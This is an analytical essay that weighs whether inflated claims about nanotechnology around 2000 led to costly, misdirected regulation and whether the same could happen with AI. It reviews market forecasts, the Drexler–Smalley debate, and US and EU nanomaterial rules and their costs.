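# Does the Nanotechnology Precedent Predict Misdirected AI Regulation?

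## The argument from nanotechnology to AI

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where a nanometre is one billionth of a metre. Around the year 2000, its place in public life was much like that of artificial intelligence (AI) now. Governments launched research programmes, officials and investors repeated a forecast of a trillion-dollar market, and a few well-known technologists warned that the technology might end life on Earth. One warning about AI, based on that history, is that inflated claims about nanotechnology led to costly, badly aimed regulation and that inflated claims about AI will do the same. This warning is hard to check, partly because "nanotechnology" has meant two different things.

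### Two things called nanotechnology

A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, a strand of human DNA is 2.5 nanometres across and a gold atom is about a third of a nanometre across, according to *Just How Small Is “Nano”?* by the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's nanotechnology research programme. Matter can behave differently at this scale, partly because cutting something up increases its total surface area. In the NNI's example, a piece of chocolate has about 26 square centimetres of surface. Cutting it into cubes one nanometre wide would increase that to 510 million square centimetres, about the area of ten football fields.

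Many chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a nanoscale powder can react where a lump would not. Gold in a ring is almost inert, but gold particles work as a catalyst when they are small enough. Quantum effects also change how a material behaves at different sizes. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives the example of cadmium selenide crystals, which glow blue when they are very small and red when they are a little larger. Knowing about these effects is not enough to predict whether a given particle will be useful or harmful. A change in reactivity might make a substance a better catalyst, or more toxic than it is in bulk.

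A *nanomaterial* is a material whose particles or structures measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The "roughly" is a real difficulty, since definitions vary from one law and one laboratory to the next. Dionne, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, sets the upper limit of the nanoscale at 1,000 nanometres, ten times the usual figure. Nor are nanomaterials necessarily new. Tyre makers have used carbon black, a fine carbon powder, since the 1930s, and the world produces around ten million tonnes of it a year. Tim Harper, who founded a nanotechnology consultancy during the boom, complains in Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*|

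 that the single label covered sunscreen, polishing slurry, semiconductor devices and drug delivery. "A scale of measurement is not a market segment," Harper writes.

In its older sense, nanotechnology meant *molecular manufacturing*, the use of machines to build products by placing molecules one by one. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he described "replicating assemblers" that could also build more machines like themselves. He later dropped self-copying as needlessly complex and described desktop-sized factories instead, but films and novels had already taken up the original idea.

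The word "nanotechnology" then spread to other research. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalls that researchers working on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found that calling their work nanotechnology greatly increased interest in it. The NNI then funded that kind of research and kept its distance from Drexler's. This is Drexler's account, and he had a grievance, but The New Atlantis, a US magazine, also reported that no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology he proposed. The Foresight Institute's *From Nanotech to Zettatech* observes that the public's chief worries came from the older meaning of the word, while researchers had settled on the newer one. So the most prominent fears were often about a different technology from the most prominent promises.

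### From 1986 to 2026

Three years after *Engines of Creation*, two IBM researchers moved 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. President Clinton announced the NNI in January 2000, and in the same year the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* of grey goo, the imagined disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world. NNI funding began in 2001, and Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2003. That year Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in print over whether molecular assemblers could work. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported on the field's opportunities and uncertainties in 2004, and the European Commission published an action plan in 2005. According to Coenen (2022), in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, the fiercest public controversies took place in France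 between 2005 and 2009. European regulators later wrote a size-based definition of nanomaterials and brought "nanoforms" into REACH, the EU's law on registering and assessing chemicals. By 2021 scholars of the field agreed that the hype was over. Two years later three chemists won the Nobel Prize for quantum dots, nanometre-sized crystals. The NNI was still running in 2026, when a budget request of $1.45 billion brought its total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion.

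### The premises

Sources usually make only part of the argument from nanotechnology to AI. In *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing*, Gizmodo quotes investors from the early 2000s and asks whether any of it sounds familiar. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that overestimating AI's capabilities can enable "misguided or detrimental policy", but does not base this on the nanotechnology precedent.

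*Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) comes closest to tracing the whole chain. Frederick Klaessig represented a chemical manufacturer on industry and standards committees while regulators were deciding how to handle nanomaterials, so the paper gives the view of an insider with a stake in the issue. Klaessig uses *promissory claim* as a neutral term for hype, meaning a claim of future success made to win money or support. The NNI's central promissory claim, that "unique phenomena" appear at the nanoscale, helped win budgets. It also reached the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which judges a new chemical partly by comparing it with similar ones already on sale. If the government's own scientists said these materials were fundamentally new, the agency could hardly assume that a similar chemical existed or that its standard tests would detect the danger.

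Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. People made inflated claims about nanotechnology.
2. A costly reaction followed, in regulation and in funding.
3. The inflated claims caused that reaction.
4. The reaction was misdirected.
5. AI resembles nanotechnology in the respects that matter.

Therefore, inflated claims about AI will probably misdirect AI governance.

Klaessig does not clearly endorse all of this, and describes the hurdles that followed the promises as "necessary, but unforeseen". A necessary hurdle is not an obvious example of misdirection.

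The argument also requires more than it seems to, because all five premises must be true. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if the nanotechnology precedent is irrelevant to AI rules, those rules might still be badly aimed for some other reason.

### Inflated claims

An *inflated claim* is one that went beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not it later came true. In January 2000 Clinton promised devices that would "translate foreign languages as fast as you can talk". Phones now come close to doing that, but the claim was still inflated if nobody in 2000 had good evidence that such devices were near.

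Some inflated claims are about capability (what a technology can do or will soon do), such as Clinton's promise of molecular computers "the size of a teardrop" with a supercomputer's power. Others are about risk (what harm a technology does or could do), such as the prediction that nanobots would inevitably run amok and eat the world.

Inflated claims about capability and inflated claims about risk could misdirect policy in different ways. An inflated capability claim might lead a regulator to demand evidence about properties that a material does not have, which is roughly what Klaessig describes. An inflated risk claim might lead lawmakers to guard against the wrong danger. The University of Oxford's *Hype in AI* warns that hype about dangers can end in overreaction or in "hiding under the blankets and ignoring the problems".

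Claims about risk and claims about capability are harder to separate with AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts a 2023 US Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that "we're not that close" to it. Altman's warning about risk rested on a claim about capability, which Marcus disputed.

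### Misdirected rules

Regulation is *misdirected* when its triggers or the effort put into it do not match the harm it is meant to prevent. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation*, a January 2026 review, gives a plausible example: rules based only on a substance's chemical identity or total mass often miss the relevant risks, because particles also differ in their coatings and surfaces. A weight threshold can exempt a small batch of a highly reactive material while covering a large batch of an inert one.

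People who dislike a rule often call it misdirected when they mean something else:

- **Strict.** The EPA allowed limited sales of carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow threads of carbon, under orders that covered protective equipment, environmental releases and production volumes. Those are demanding terms, but they bear directly on how much of the material reaches people.
- **Early.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires staged trials before a new drug goes on sale. It does not wait for injured patients.
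- **Expensive.** Testing aircraft before they fly takes a lot of money and time, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* counts civil aviation among the fields where such testing gives strong assurance of safety.

In *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis objects that governments are writing AI rules "based on predictions of potential harm, not actual harm". He also expects the burden of compliance to stifle innovation. These objections to the rules' timing and burden may be right, but on their own they do not establish premise 4 or its equivalent for AI, since a rule can come before the harm and still be aimed at it.

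### What would count against each premise

**Premise 1 (the claims were inflated)** would fail if the people making the big forecasts had good grounds for them at the time. Whether a forecast came true is not enough to settle this, so the evidence has to come from what forecasters knew around 2000. It also has to concern the technology being forecast, because a flaw in Drexler's assemblers is weak evidence against a forecast for coatings and computer chips.

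**Premise 2 (a costly reaction followed)** would look weak if budgets held up and the new rules added little to what chemical firms already had to do. Klaessig provides some evidence of this kind, reporting that the EPA eventually decided it had no authority to treat size as decisive under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US law on industrial chemicals. The agency therefore had no basis for reopening the listings of carbon black or silver. But makers of carbon nanotubes had to supply safety data firm by firm, which cost money.

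**Premise 3 (the claims caused the reaction)** is probably the hardest to establish, because a reaction can follow a boom without being caused by it. Regulators may have been responding to laboratory results, or to the recent fight over genetically modified crops. Documents showing that they relied on toxicology and gave no weight to the promises would count heavily against this premise, as would evidence that they treated new chemicals nobody had hyped in a similar way. Comparing agencies helps a little. The FDA faced the same NNI rhetoric as the EPA and coped with it much more easily, which Klaessig attributes to its long practice of testing drug makers' promises in stages. If that is right, inflated claims were at most part of the cause, and the regulator's existing procedures were another part.

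**Premise 4 (the reaction was misdirected)** would be false if the rules mostly followed toxicity and exposure, even where they began with particle size as a *proxy trigger*, an easily measured quantity that decides whether a rule applies. A crude trigger does less damage if officials then examine the actual hazard. Evidence that harmful materials escaped the rules while regulators spent their effort on harmless ones would support the premise.

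**Premise 5 (AI is alike in the respects that matter)** depends on the other four, because the respects that matter are whichever ones produced the nanotechnology outcome. Similar excitement in the press is not enough. If the EPA's trouble came from having to take "unique phenomena" on trust, the premise is weaker where AI regulators can test a system directly or are acting on harms that have already happened. Klaessig rates AI "like" nanotechnology in its promissory claims but "unlike" it in how receptive regulators are likely to be, since in 2021 nobody knew which agencies would regulate AI or how.

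People who took part in the same history also draw opposite lessons from it. Klaessig remembers promises that later became regulatory hurdles. Andrew Maynard, who worked on nanotechnology's risks for the US government, and a co-author argued in The Conversation in 2023 that the field was right to bring in outsiders and critics early, and that AI should do the same. Harper remembers an investment bubble that burst while the useful work continued under other names.

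## What nanotechnology was said to promise, and what arrived

Drexler made the largest promise first. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that assemblers could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, which would let people make nearly anything the laws of nature allow, from rocket engines to devices that repair living cells. He set no date. In 2000, officials seeking money for the NNI promised much less, but they spoke for a government and soon put dollar figures on their promises.

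### Winning the money

In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, delivered on 21 January 2000, Clinton (2000) asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel and a fraction of the weight, a device the size of a sugar cube that would hold all the information in the Library of Congress, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. He said some of these goals would take "20 or more years".

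This speech was careful by the standards of the boom. The lines that people now quote against Clinton come from his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2000), given six days later, where he said researchers would "soon" bring instant translation and teardrop-sized computers.

Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, an economic adviser, both campaigned for the initiative inside the White House. They recall working with researchers to find goals that were ambitious but plausible and that the public would easily grasp, including the sugar cube. The White House (2000) press release described these goals cautiously, as "potential breakthroughs that may be possible", but its headline was about the next industrial revolution. Gallo (2009), who studied the initiative's language, points out that this sort of slogan assumes that spending on nanotechnology will transform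 society and that the transformation will be a good one.

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, first had to persuade other agencies to back nanotechnology. Klaessig reports a 2019 talk in which Roco said he had five months in 1999 to get five or six agencies to name it as a top priority. He went to people at "the right level", meaning under secretaries or chief science officers, and brought each of them a "surprise", something to "spark the imagination". Modest proposals did not work, he said, because "if it's an improvement people are not interested." He told NASA about rockets that would be 30% lighter and the National Institutes of Health about changing the body's metabolism. He said these claims were based on "preliminary material" from seed projects at each agency.

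Klaessig is fairly relaxed about this, because the officials had technical training, knew that a budget pitch is a prediction which only funded research can test, and acted as a kind of peer review when they questioned it. That defence seems only half right, because the reviewers stood to receive some of the money. Klaessig objects more to how claims made to colleagues then spread into workshops, public talks and legislation. By 2003 Roco's public talks included a market forecast, and the nanotechnology Act of that year called for research on the social consequences of "enhancing human intelligence" and of AI that exceeds human capacity. A ten-year programme in materials science was unlikely to produce either.

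### A trillion dollars of what?

The forecast that nanotechnology would bring in $1 trillion of revenue a year by 2015 came from an NSF workshop in 2000. It was usually accompanied by a forecast of two million nanotechnology workers, which probably isn't independent evidence. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) estimates the workforce by assuming $500,000 of revenue per worker, and $1 trillion divided by $500,000 is two million.

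In an early, rather loose version of the claim, *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* estimated, drawing on information from industry, that about $1 trillion of products would be "affected by nanotechnology" in 10 to 15 years. People later dropped the word "affected" and quoted the number as the size of the nanotechnology market. The consultancy Cientifica repeated the workforce figure as 200 million, which was a hundred times too high.

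The gap between those two readings is enormous, and an example from Cientifica's own report shows why. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, written about 2007 for a nanotechnology news site, picks it out of the small print. A dose of a drug sells for $100 and contains a tenth of a gram of nanomaterial, which costs 10 cents. If an analyst counts the nanomaterial, each dose adds $0.10 to the market. If the analyst counts the product, each dose adds $100:

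$100 ÷ $0.10 = 1,000

So the market grows a thousandfold without anybody selling one more dose. Lux Research, the analyst firm behind the most widely quoted figures, did the same with cars, counting the full price of a Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. Nanowerk aptly compares this to pigments. Americans buy $2 billion to $3 billion of pigment a year, and nobody counts the full price of every painted, printed or dyed object as part of the pigment market.

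Lux did keep track of the difference. A chart of its method that reached the Senate Commerce Committee divides the business into three stages: raw nanomaterials such as nanotubes, intermediate goods such as coatings and memory chips, and the "nano-enabled" products that contain them, such as cars, clothing, aeroplanes and processed food. Nearly all the money is in the last stage. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *$2.6 trillion in products will incorporate emerging nanotechnology* (2004) reported that Lux predicted $2.6 trillion of such products for 2014 but expected sales of basic nanomaterials to reach only $13 billion, or half of one per cent of that amount.

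Lux counted $1,014 billion of nano-enabled products for 2013. The National Science Foundation's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014) announced the result, and in the text that Lab Manager reprinted, the NSF said its target had been met "two years earlier than estimated". The NSF had made the forecast and paid for part of the count. This doesn't make the count wrong, and Lux was measuring roughly what the early wording described, products "affected by nanotechnology". But a forecast worded that loosely is easy to meet. The figure is also not very firm, since Roco now gives $1,190 billion for the same year, with a lower share for the United States than the NSF announced.

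Another firm, BCC Research, counted far less as nanotechnology. Its *Nanotechnology* (2010) forecast a little over $26 billion for 2015, about 39 times less than Lux's total for 2013. In a press release that September, BCC Research attributed nearly $20 billion of this to nanomaterials and most of the rest to "nanotools". The count was not especially strict, since it included nanomaterials that had been in commercial use for years. eLCOSH's *Nanotechnology* (2014), a notice in an online library on construction safety, gives BCC Research's figure for 2013 as $22.9 billion, about 44 times less than Lux's for the same year.

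More recent American figures vary just as widely. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which runs the NNI day to day, cites census data in which some 3,700 companies in nanotechnology research and development reported $42 billion of revenue for 2017. It also cites a study in which researchers reached $268 billion to $297 billion for 2022 after adding chips and microelectronics, and thought even that was too low. Roco estimates $750 billion for the United States in 2020.

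| Figure | Year | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,014 billion | 2013 | Lux Research | Full price of finished goods that contain nanotechnology, worldwide |
| $22.9 billion | 2013 | BCC Research | Mostly sales of nanomaterials and nanotools, worldwide |
| $42 billion | 2017 | US Census Bureau | Revenue of US companies in nanotechnology research and development |
| $268–297 billion | 2022 | Study cited by the coordination office | A broader US estimate that includes chips and microelectronics |

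There is a serious defence of the large market figures, which count the full price of products containing nanomaterials. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* argues that if a $100 drug works only because 10 cents' worth of nanoparticles deliver it, the full $100 depends on nanotechnology. It grants that a few nanoparticles in the paint don't make a whole Mercedes a nanotechnology product.

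This is true, but the same argument works for every other essential ingredient. We could also credit the full $100 to the active molecule, and again to the sterile vial, and the total would soon be several times the price of the dose. A fairer measure is how much more people pay because of the nanotechnology. Lux told *Nano World* (2006), a UPI news column, that nano-enabled goods sold for 11% more on average than comparable products. On the $30 billion of goods that Lux counted for 2005, the premium comes to about $3 billion. If the same 11% held in 2013, which is very uncertain, about $100 billion of the $1,014 billion was extra value, which is far more than the nanomaterials cost but about a tenth of the headline figure.

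Lux's own forecasts did worse than the NSF's. Its forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014 was based on nanotechnology being in every computer and consumer electronics device, 23% of drugs and 21% of cars, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review of the NNI. By August 2008 Lux was describing nanotechnology as "over-hyped earlier in this decade" while forecasting $3.1 trillion for 2015, according to IndustryWeek's *Nanotechnology's Commercial Impact* (2008). Lux then cut its forecast by 21%, to $2.5 trillion, because of the recession, according to Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009).

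None of these came close, even by Lux's generous count. To reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, sales would have had to grow by 156% that year, after growing by 39% the year before. Roco's table does not show sales of $3 trillion until 2020.

The starting point was also unclear. Of the $158 billion in nanotechnology revenue that Lux found for 2004, 92% came from established materials and processes, and Lux's claims about growth concerned the other 8%. Roco starts from $30 billion in 2000. But Klaessig notes that the NNI's plan from that year mentioned a $34 billion market for catalysts and another $34 billion for a type of computer memory that relies on nanoscale magnetic effects. Since more than one starting point is defensible, "doubling every three years" depends a lot on which old products an analyst leaves out.

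### Could assemblers work?

None of the market forecasts included Drexler's machines, because nobody knew how to price them. A separate dispute over whether the machines could exist began in 2001, when Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* that they could not.

Smalley had two objections. The first was "fat fingers". When two atoms join in a chemical reaction, perhaps five to fifteen atoms around them shift at the same time. A machine with full control of the reaction would need to hold all of these atoms, and its fingers would also be made of atoms. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* quotes him as saying "there just isn't enough room" in a space about a nanometre wide. The second objection was "sticky fingers". An atom that bonds to the manipulator well enough to be carried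 may not come off at the right moment.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that year, and Drexler continued the argument in open letters that led to a published exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot on the workpiece, where an ordinary chemical reaction would attach it. Cells already contain something similar. The ribosome builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of genetic material, without gripping each atom separately.

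Smalley accepted Drexler's example of the ribosome but replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use without water. Drexler said it would use mechanically guided reactions in a dry environment, with accurate positioning replacing the random collisions that occur in a liquid. To him, the ribosome showed only that programmable assembly was possible and did not limit what such machines could make. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together gave far too little control to make them react as intended. By the end they had largely stopped discussing chemistry, and Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

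Smalley's objections work well against a machine that grips every atom, and much less well against the one Drexler said he was proposing. But nobody had built Drexler's design or tested his calculations on a working system. In 2006, a National Research Council committee similarly found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could carry out, or its speed, accuracy and efficiency, and it recommended experiments.

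In 2003 a Japanese group used only mechanical contact from a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. Ten years later David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds roughly 20 a second. These experiments count against the broadest version of Smalley's case, that mechanical control of chemistry cannot work, but they are a very long way from a desktop factory. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or shown that one is impossible.

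*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* sides with Smalley, partly on practical grounds. Its author, who studied nanotechnology in India and initially supported Drexler, points out that IBM took 22 hours to arrange 35 xenon atoms at four degrees above absolute zero, and that the products people actually buy come from chemistry. These are good reasons to doubt that assemblers were near in 2000, but weaker reasons to think they can never work, since hardly anyone was funding attempts to build them.

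### What arrived

Manufacturers can tune a screen's colours by controlling the size of crystals called quantum dots. Many televisions now contain them, usually labelled "QLED" or with a brand name, without the word "nano".

Lipid nanoparticles have probably mattered more. These tiny balls of fatty molecules protect messenger RNA, which holds genetic instructions, and carry it into cells. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines would not have worked without them. The older idea of nanotechnology was still common enough that Reuters published a fact check explaining that the vaccines contained no nanorobots.

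Other medicines arrived with less publicity. Klaessig cites FDA figures showing 359 applications for drugs containing nanomaterials between 1970 and 2015. Of these, 234 were requests to begin human trials, and 15% of the drugs in that group were eventually approved, slightly better than the rate for other drugs.

The computer chip is nanotechnology's biggest success by value. In Roco's table, chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres rise from nothing in 2000 to about 60% of semiconductor revenue in 2010 and 80 to 90% in 2020. But chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the features passed below 100 nanometres. Nanowerk complained at the time that the analysts' definition was turning an old industry into a nanotechnology industry for continuing what it already did. Roco's table has a second row for chips that show distinctively nanoscale behaviour, which was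 supposed to be what made the size special. Their share in 2010 was only about 30%, half that of the chips that qualified by size.

The same problem of credit affects the other products. The discoveries behind the quantum-dot Nobel Prize date from the early 1980s and 1993, well before the NNI. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* also lists the gene-editing tool CRISPR among the things nanotechnology made possible, but CRISPR comes from bacterial immune systems. It traces OLED screens to quantum-dot research, but they grew out of work on thin films of organic compounds. If nanotechnology included everything small, it would get credit for almost any success at that scale.

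Meanwhile, some of the materials featured most in promotional literature stayed niche products. Klaessig gives annual production of a little over 250 tonnes for carbon nanotubes and 70 tonnes for nanosilver. Both are a tiny fraction of the output of carbon black, which the NNI had overlooked in its market arguments. BCC put worldwide sales of carbon nanotubes at about $100 million in 2009.

### Scoring the promises

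The sugar-cube-sized memory device has the best claim to have come true of the promises in Clinton's Caltech speech. The White House release set a target of "multi-terabit" memory, and fingernail-sized cards that hold eight terabits (one terabyte) have been on sale since 2019. Individual carbon nanotubes exceed the goal of ten times the strength of steel, but no beam with that strength is on sale. Clinton's goal for cancer was to detect tumours of only a few cells, but doctors still mostly find tumours that already contain millions. Neither of these last two goals has strictly failed, because "20 or more years" sets no deadline.

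The teardrop computer, promised "soon," took more than twenty years and arrived in another form. A modern phone chip does roughly as many calculations a second as the fastest supercomputer of January 2000, if one ignores the chip's lower precision, but it is made of silicon and is larger than a teardrop. In medicine, too, Drexler's readers expected machines that repair cells but got a fatty particle that delivers instructions to cells.

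Lux's forecasts for 2014 and 2015 failed outright. We cannot judge Drexler's prediction of assemblers, because he gave no date and the physics is unsettled. We cannot really judge the NSF's trillion-dollar forecast either. Lux's total for 2013 was just over a trillion dollars, while BCC's was about 2% of that amount, and the people quoting the forecast rarely said what it was meant to count.

Whether these claims were inflated depends on what the people making them knew at the time, and their own accounts are the best evidence of that. Roco remembers choosing surprises over improvements based on preliminary work. The NSF admitted in 2014 that critics had challenged its forecast because nano-enabled products "were unknown at the time". On that evidence, the first premise holds for the trillion-dollar market as officials and investors presented it, for the rockets and for Clinton's "soon".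 It is much weaker for the Caltech speech, because the president told his audience how long they might have to wait.

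## What governments did about nanotechnology, and what it cost

The second premise is that a costly reaction followed the inflated claims. Counting measures that were only proposed would overstate the regulatory part of that reaction. Campaigners called for a moratorium that no government adopted, and officials estimated the cost of several rules that never took effect. A fairer test is to list the duties firms had to meet and look for evidence of what they spent on them.

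### American rules

In January 2008 the EPA began by inviting manufacturers to submit what they knew about their nanomaterials under the voluntary Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. Kimbrell (2009), in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*, reports that after a year the agency had 29 submissions, covering less than a tenth of the nanomaterials it believed were on sale, and that only four companies were willing to do more tests. A similar British scheme collected eleven submissions in two years. George Kimbrell was a lawyer for the Center for Food Safety, which campaigned for compulsory rules, but his explanation is convincing. A firm already selling a product had little to gain by drawing a regulator's attention to it. One consultant advised "Don't test yourself out of a product" at an industry conference in 2009.

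The EPA had stronger powers over chemicals that were new to the market. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a firm must notify the agency before it makes a chemical that is not on the official inventory, and the agency then reviews the risks. In an October 2008 notice, which R&D World's *How the new regulatory environment will affect manufacturers* covered at the time, the EPA clarified that a carbon nanotube could count as a new chemical even though other forms of carbon were already on the inventory. The maker of such a nanotube therefore had to notify the agency, and the resulting reviews led to the EPA's orders restricting nanotube sales.

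Between 2005 and 2020, firms filed such notices for more than 200 nanoscale materials, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. This was probably the most demanding US measure, because the review came before production. But a firm that made smaller particles of a chemical already on the inventory did not have to file a notice.

The EPA wrote its 2017 reporting rule to fill that gap. It was the first federal environmental regulation to require reporting specifically on nanoscale materials, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). *Report Your Nanoscale Materials*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, describes the rule as the end of a ten-year effort.

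Under the US EPA's rule in the Federal Register (2017), a firm must report if it makes or processes a solid with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres in order to get some property that larger particles lack. The firm states what the material is, how much it makes, how it makes and uses it, who might come into contact with it, and what health and safety data it already has, but it does not have to run any tests. It files once for each distinct form of the material, normally 135 days before production if the form is new, and keeps its records for three years.

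Deciding what counts as a distinct form takes some arithmetic. Under one of the EPA's tests, the firm must have changed its process to alter the material's size or properties. The average particle size and at least one surface property must also have shifted by more than seven times the standard deviation of the measurements. Suppose a powder has 50 square metres of surface per gram, with a standard deviation of 5. A new version then has to reach about

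50 + (7 × 5) = 85 square metres per gram

before it might need its own report. This wide margin stops ordinary variation between batches from triggering fresh paperwork. The EPA also exempted some small firms, small quantities for research, and any material that a firm had already notified as a new chemical since 2005. It stressed that the rule carried no presumption of either harm or safety.

In December 2006 Berkeley, California, amended its hazardous-materials code to require any facility making or using manufactured nanoparticles to report what it knew about their toxicity and how it would handle, contain and dispose of them. In January 2009 California's toxic substances department gave companies and universities that used carbon nanotubes a year to report their test methods and what they knew about how the material moves through the environment.

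The FDA mostly gave advice. Its 2014 guidance explained when a product might involve nanotechnology and encouraged firms to consult the agency early, but it was not binding. That matters little for new drugs, which need the agency's approval at any particle size, but more for cosmetics, most of which American firms can sell without approval.

### European rules

The European Union wrote nanomaterials into its product laws by name. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) lists the main duties. A company selling a cosmetic that contains a nanomaterial must put "(nano)" after the ingredient on the label. It must usually also notify the authorities six months before the product goes on sale and give them toxicological and safety data. Nanoscale colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need explicit authorisation instead.

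Food and biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents) carry the same "(nano)" label. Biocide makers must also assess the risks of nanoscale ingredients separately. If a food company significantly changes the particle size of an approved additive, the additive needs a new entry or a changed specification on the approved list. The Commission declined to extend the label to products without ingredient lists, because shoppers might take it as a warning where nobody had found a danger.

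In 2024 the Commission used the cosmetics law to ban nanoscale copper, gold, platinum and colloidal silver from cosmetics. Shops had until November 2025 to stop selling existing products that contained them.

Some countries also began tracking which nanomaterials were on their markets. France opened a compulsory register in January 2013. Every year, manufacturers, importers and distributors declare each nanomaterial they handle, its quantity and uses, and the names of their professional customers. Norway added nanomaterials to its existing chemicals register in 2013, Denmark began collecting notifications for consumer products in 2015, and Belgium opened a register in 2016, starting with substances. The French register was still running in January 2026, when the government published its latest annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026).

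A register of this kind records who handles a material, but not whether the material is dangerous. But the French authorities planned to use their register's data in a health study of workers exposed to seven nanomaterials, according to *Study to Assess the Impact of Possible Legislation to Increase Transparency* (Camboni, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), an evaluation for the Commission.

The widest European duty comes from REACH, the chemicals law run by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). REACH already applied to nanomaterials because it covers substances in every form, but companies often submitted a mixture of studies without explaining which particle sizes each one covered. Since 1 January 2020, companies have had to identify their nanoforms, the versions of a substance with nanoscale particles. They can register similar nanoforms as a set, an option ECHA explained to industry in its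 *Webinar on practical advice for registering nanoforms* (2020).

The company must also supply enough data to show that its nanoforms are safe to use. According to JD Supra, this applies to both old and new registrations. A company without a valid registration cannot legally make or import the material. The American reporting rule is much less strict, since a firm with no safety data can report that it has none.

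### What officials expected the rules to cost

The best-known American cost estimate is for testing that no agency ever required. In *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009) estimated that testing every nanomaterial already on the market would cost US industry between $249 million and $1.18 billion (Nanowerk, 2009). They used data on 329 firms, including their size and research spending. They reached the low figure by assuming that most nanomaterials are harmless and need little testing, and the high figure by assuming that all of them need the full set of tests. They also estimated that the testing could take up to 53 years at the industry's rate of investment at the time.

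These calculations are reasonable but depend on guesses about which tests a regulator would demand. *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* (2009), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, objected that nobody really knew the financial effect of testing. It cited the owner of a small firm who strongly supported testing requirements and pointed out that large companies often contract out their nanomaterial research to small ones. If so, the small firm facing ruinous test bills on its own may be less typical than it sounds.

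The Commission's forecasts for an EU-wide register varied even more, depending on what firms would have to notify. One design followed the French model, with a notification for each substance. Using French experience, consultants estimated that 14,720 companies would submit 98,760 notifications, each requiring a few hundred euros of paperwork. The forecast cost was €60 million to €145 million in the first year and €3.9 million a year after that. Most of the first-year cost was for characterisation, the laboratory work of measuring a material's particles, at roughly €3,000 to €10,000 per material.

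Another design required a notification for each use of a nanomaterial. It would have covered about 1.6 million companies, nearly half of all firms in the affected sectors, because paint, paper, plastics, cars and furniture contain nanoscale pigments and fillers. The consultants multiplied the number of companies by an average compliance cost for each sector, and the forecast rose to €5.3 billion in the first year and €2.5 billion a year afterwards. Exempting products not meant to release nanomaterials would have cut the number of companies to 53,000 and the first-year cost by about 94%, to €310 million.

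The Commission paid ECHA to run an information website, the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials, instead of building either register. The website was expected to cost about €600,000 a year after the first year and placed no new duties on firms.

Germany's environment agency had also tried to estimate the cost of an EU register, this time for products. *Assessment of Impacts of a European Register of Products Containing Nanomaterials* (Hermann, Diesner and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 5 to 8% of about 766,600 companies would have to submit notifications. It found that reusing data submitted under existing laws would save 90 to 95% of the cost for substances already registered under REACH.

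The agency acknowledged that the numbers were weak. In a preface, it complained that companies were "not interested or not able" to support the high burden they claimed with reliable figures. Many companies did not seem to know whether their products contained nanomaterials. The burden may still have been real, since a firm that doesn't know what is in its products would have a lot of work to do.

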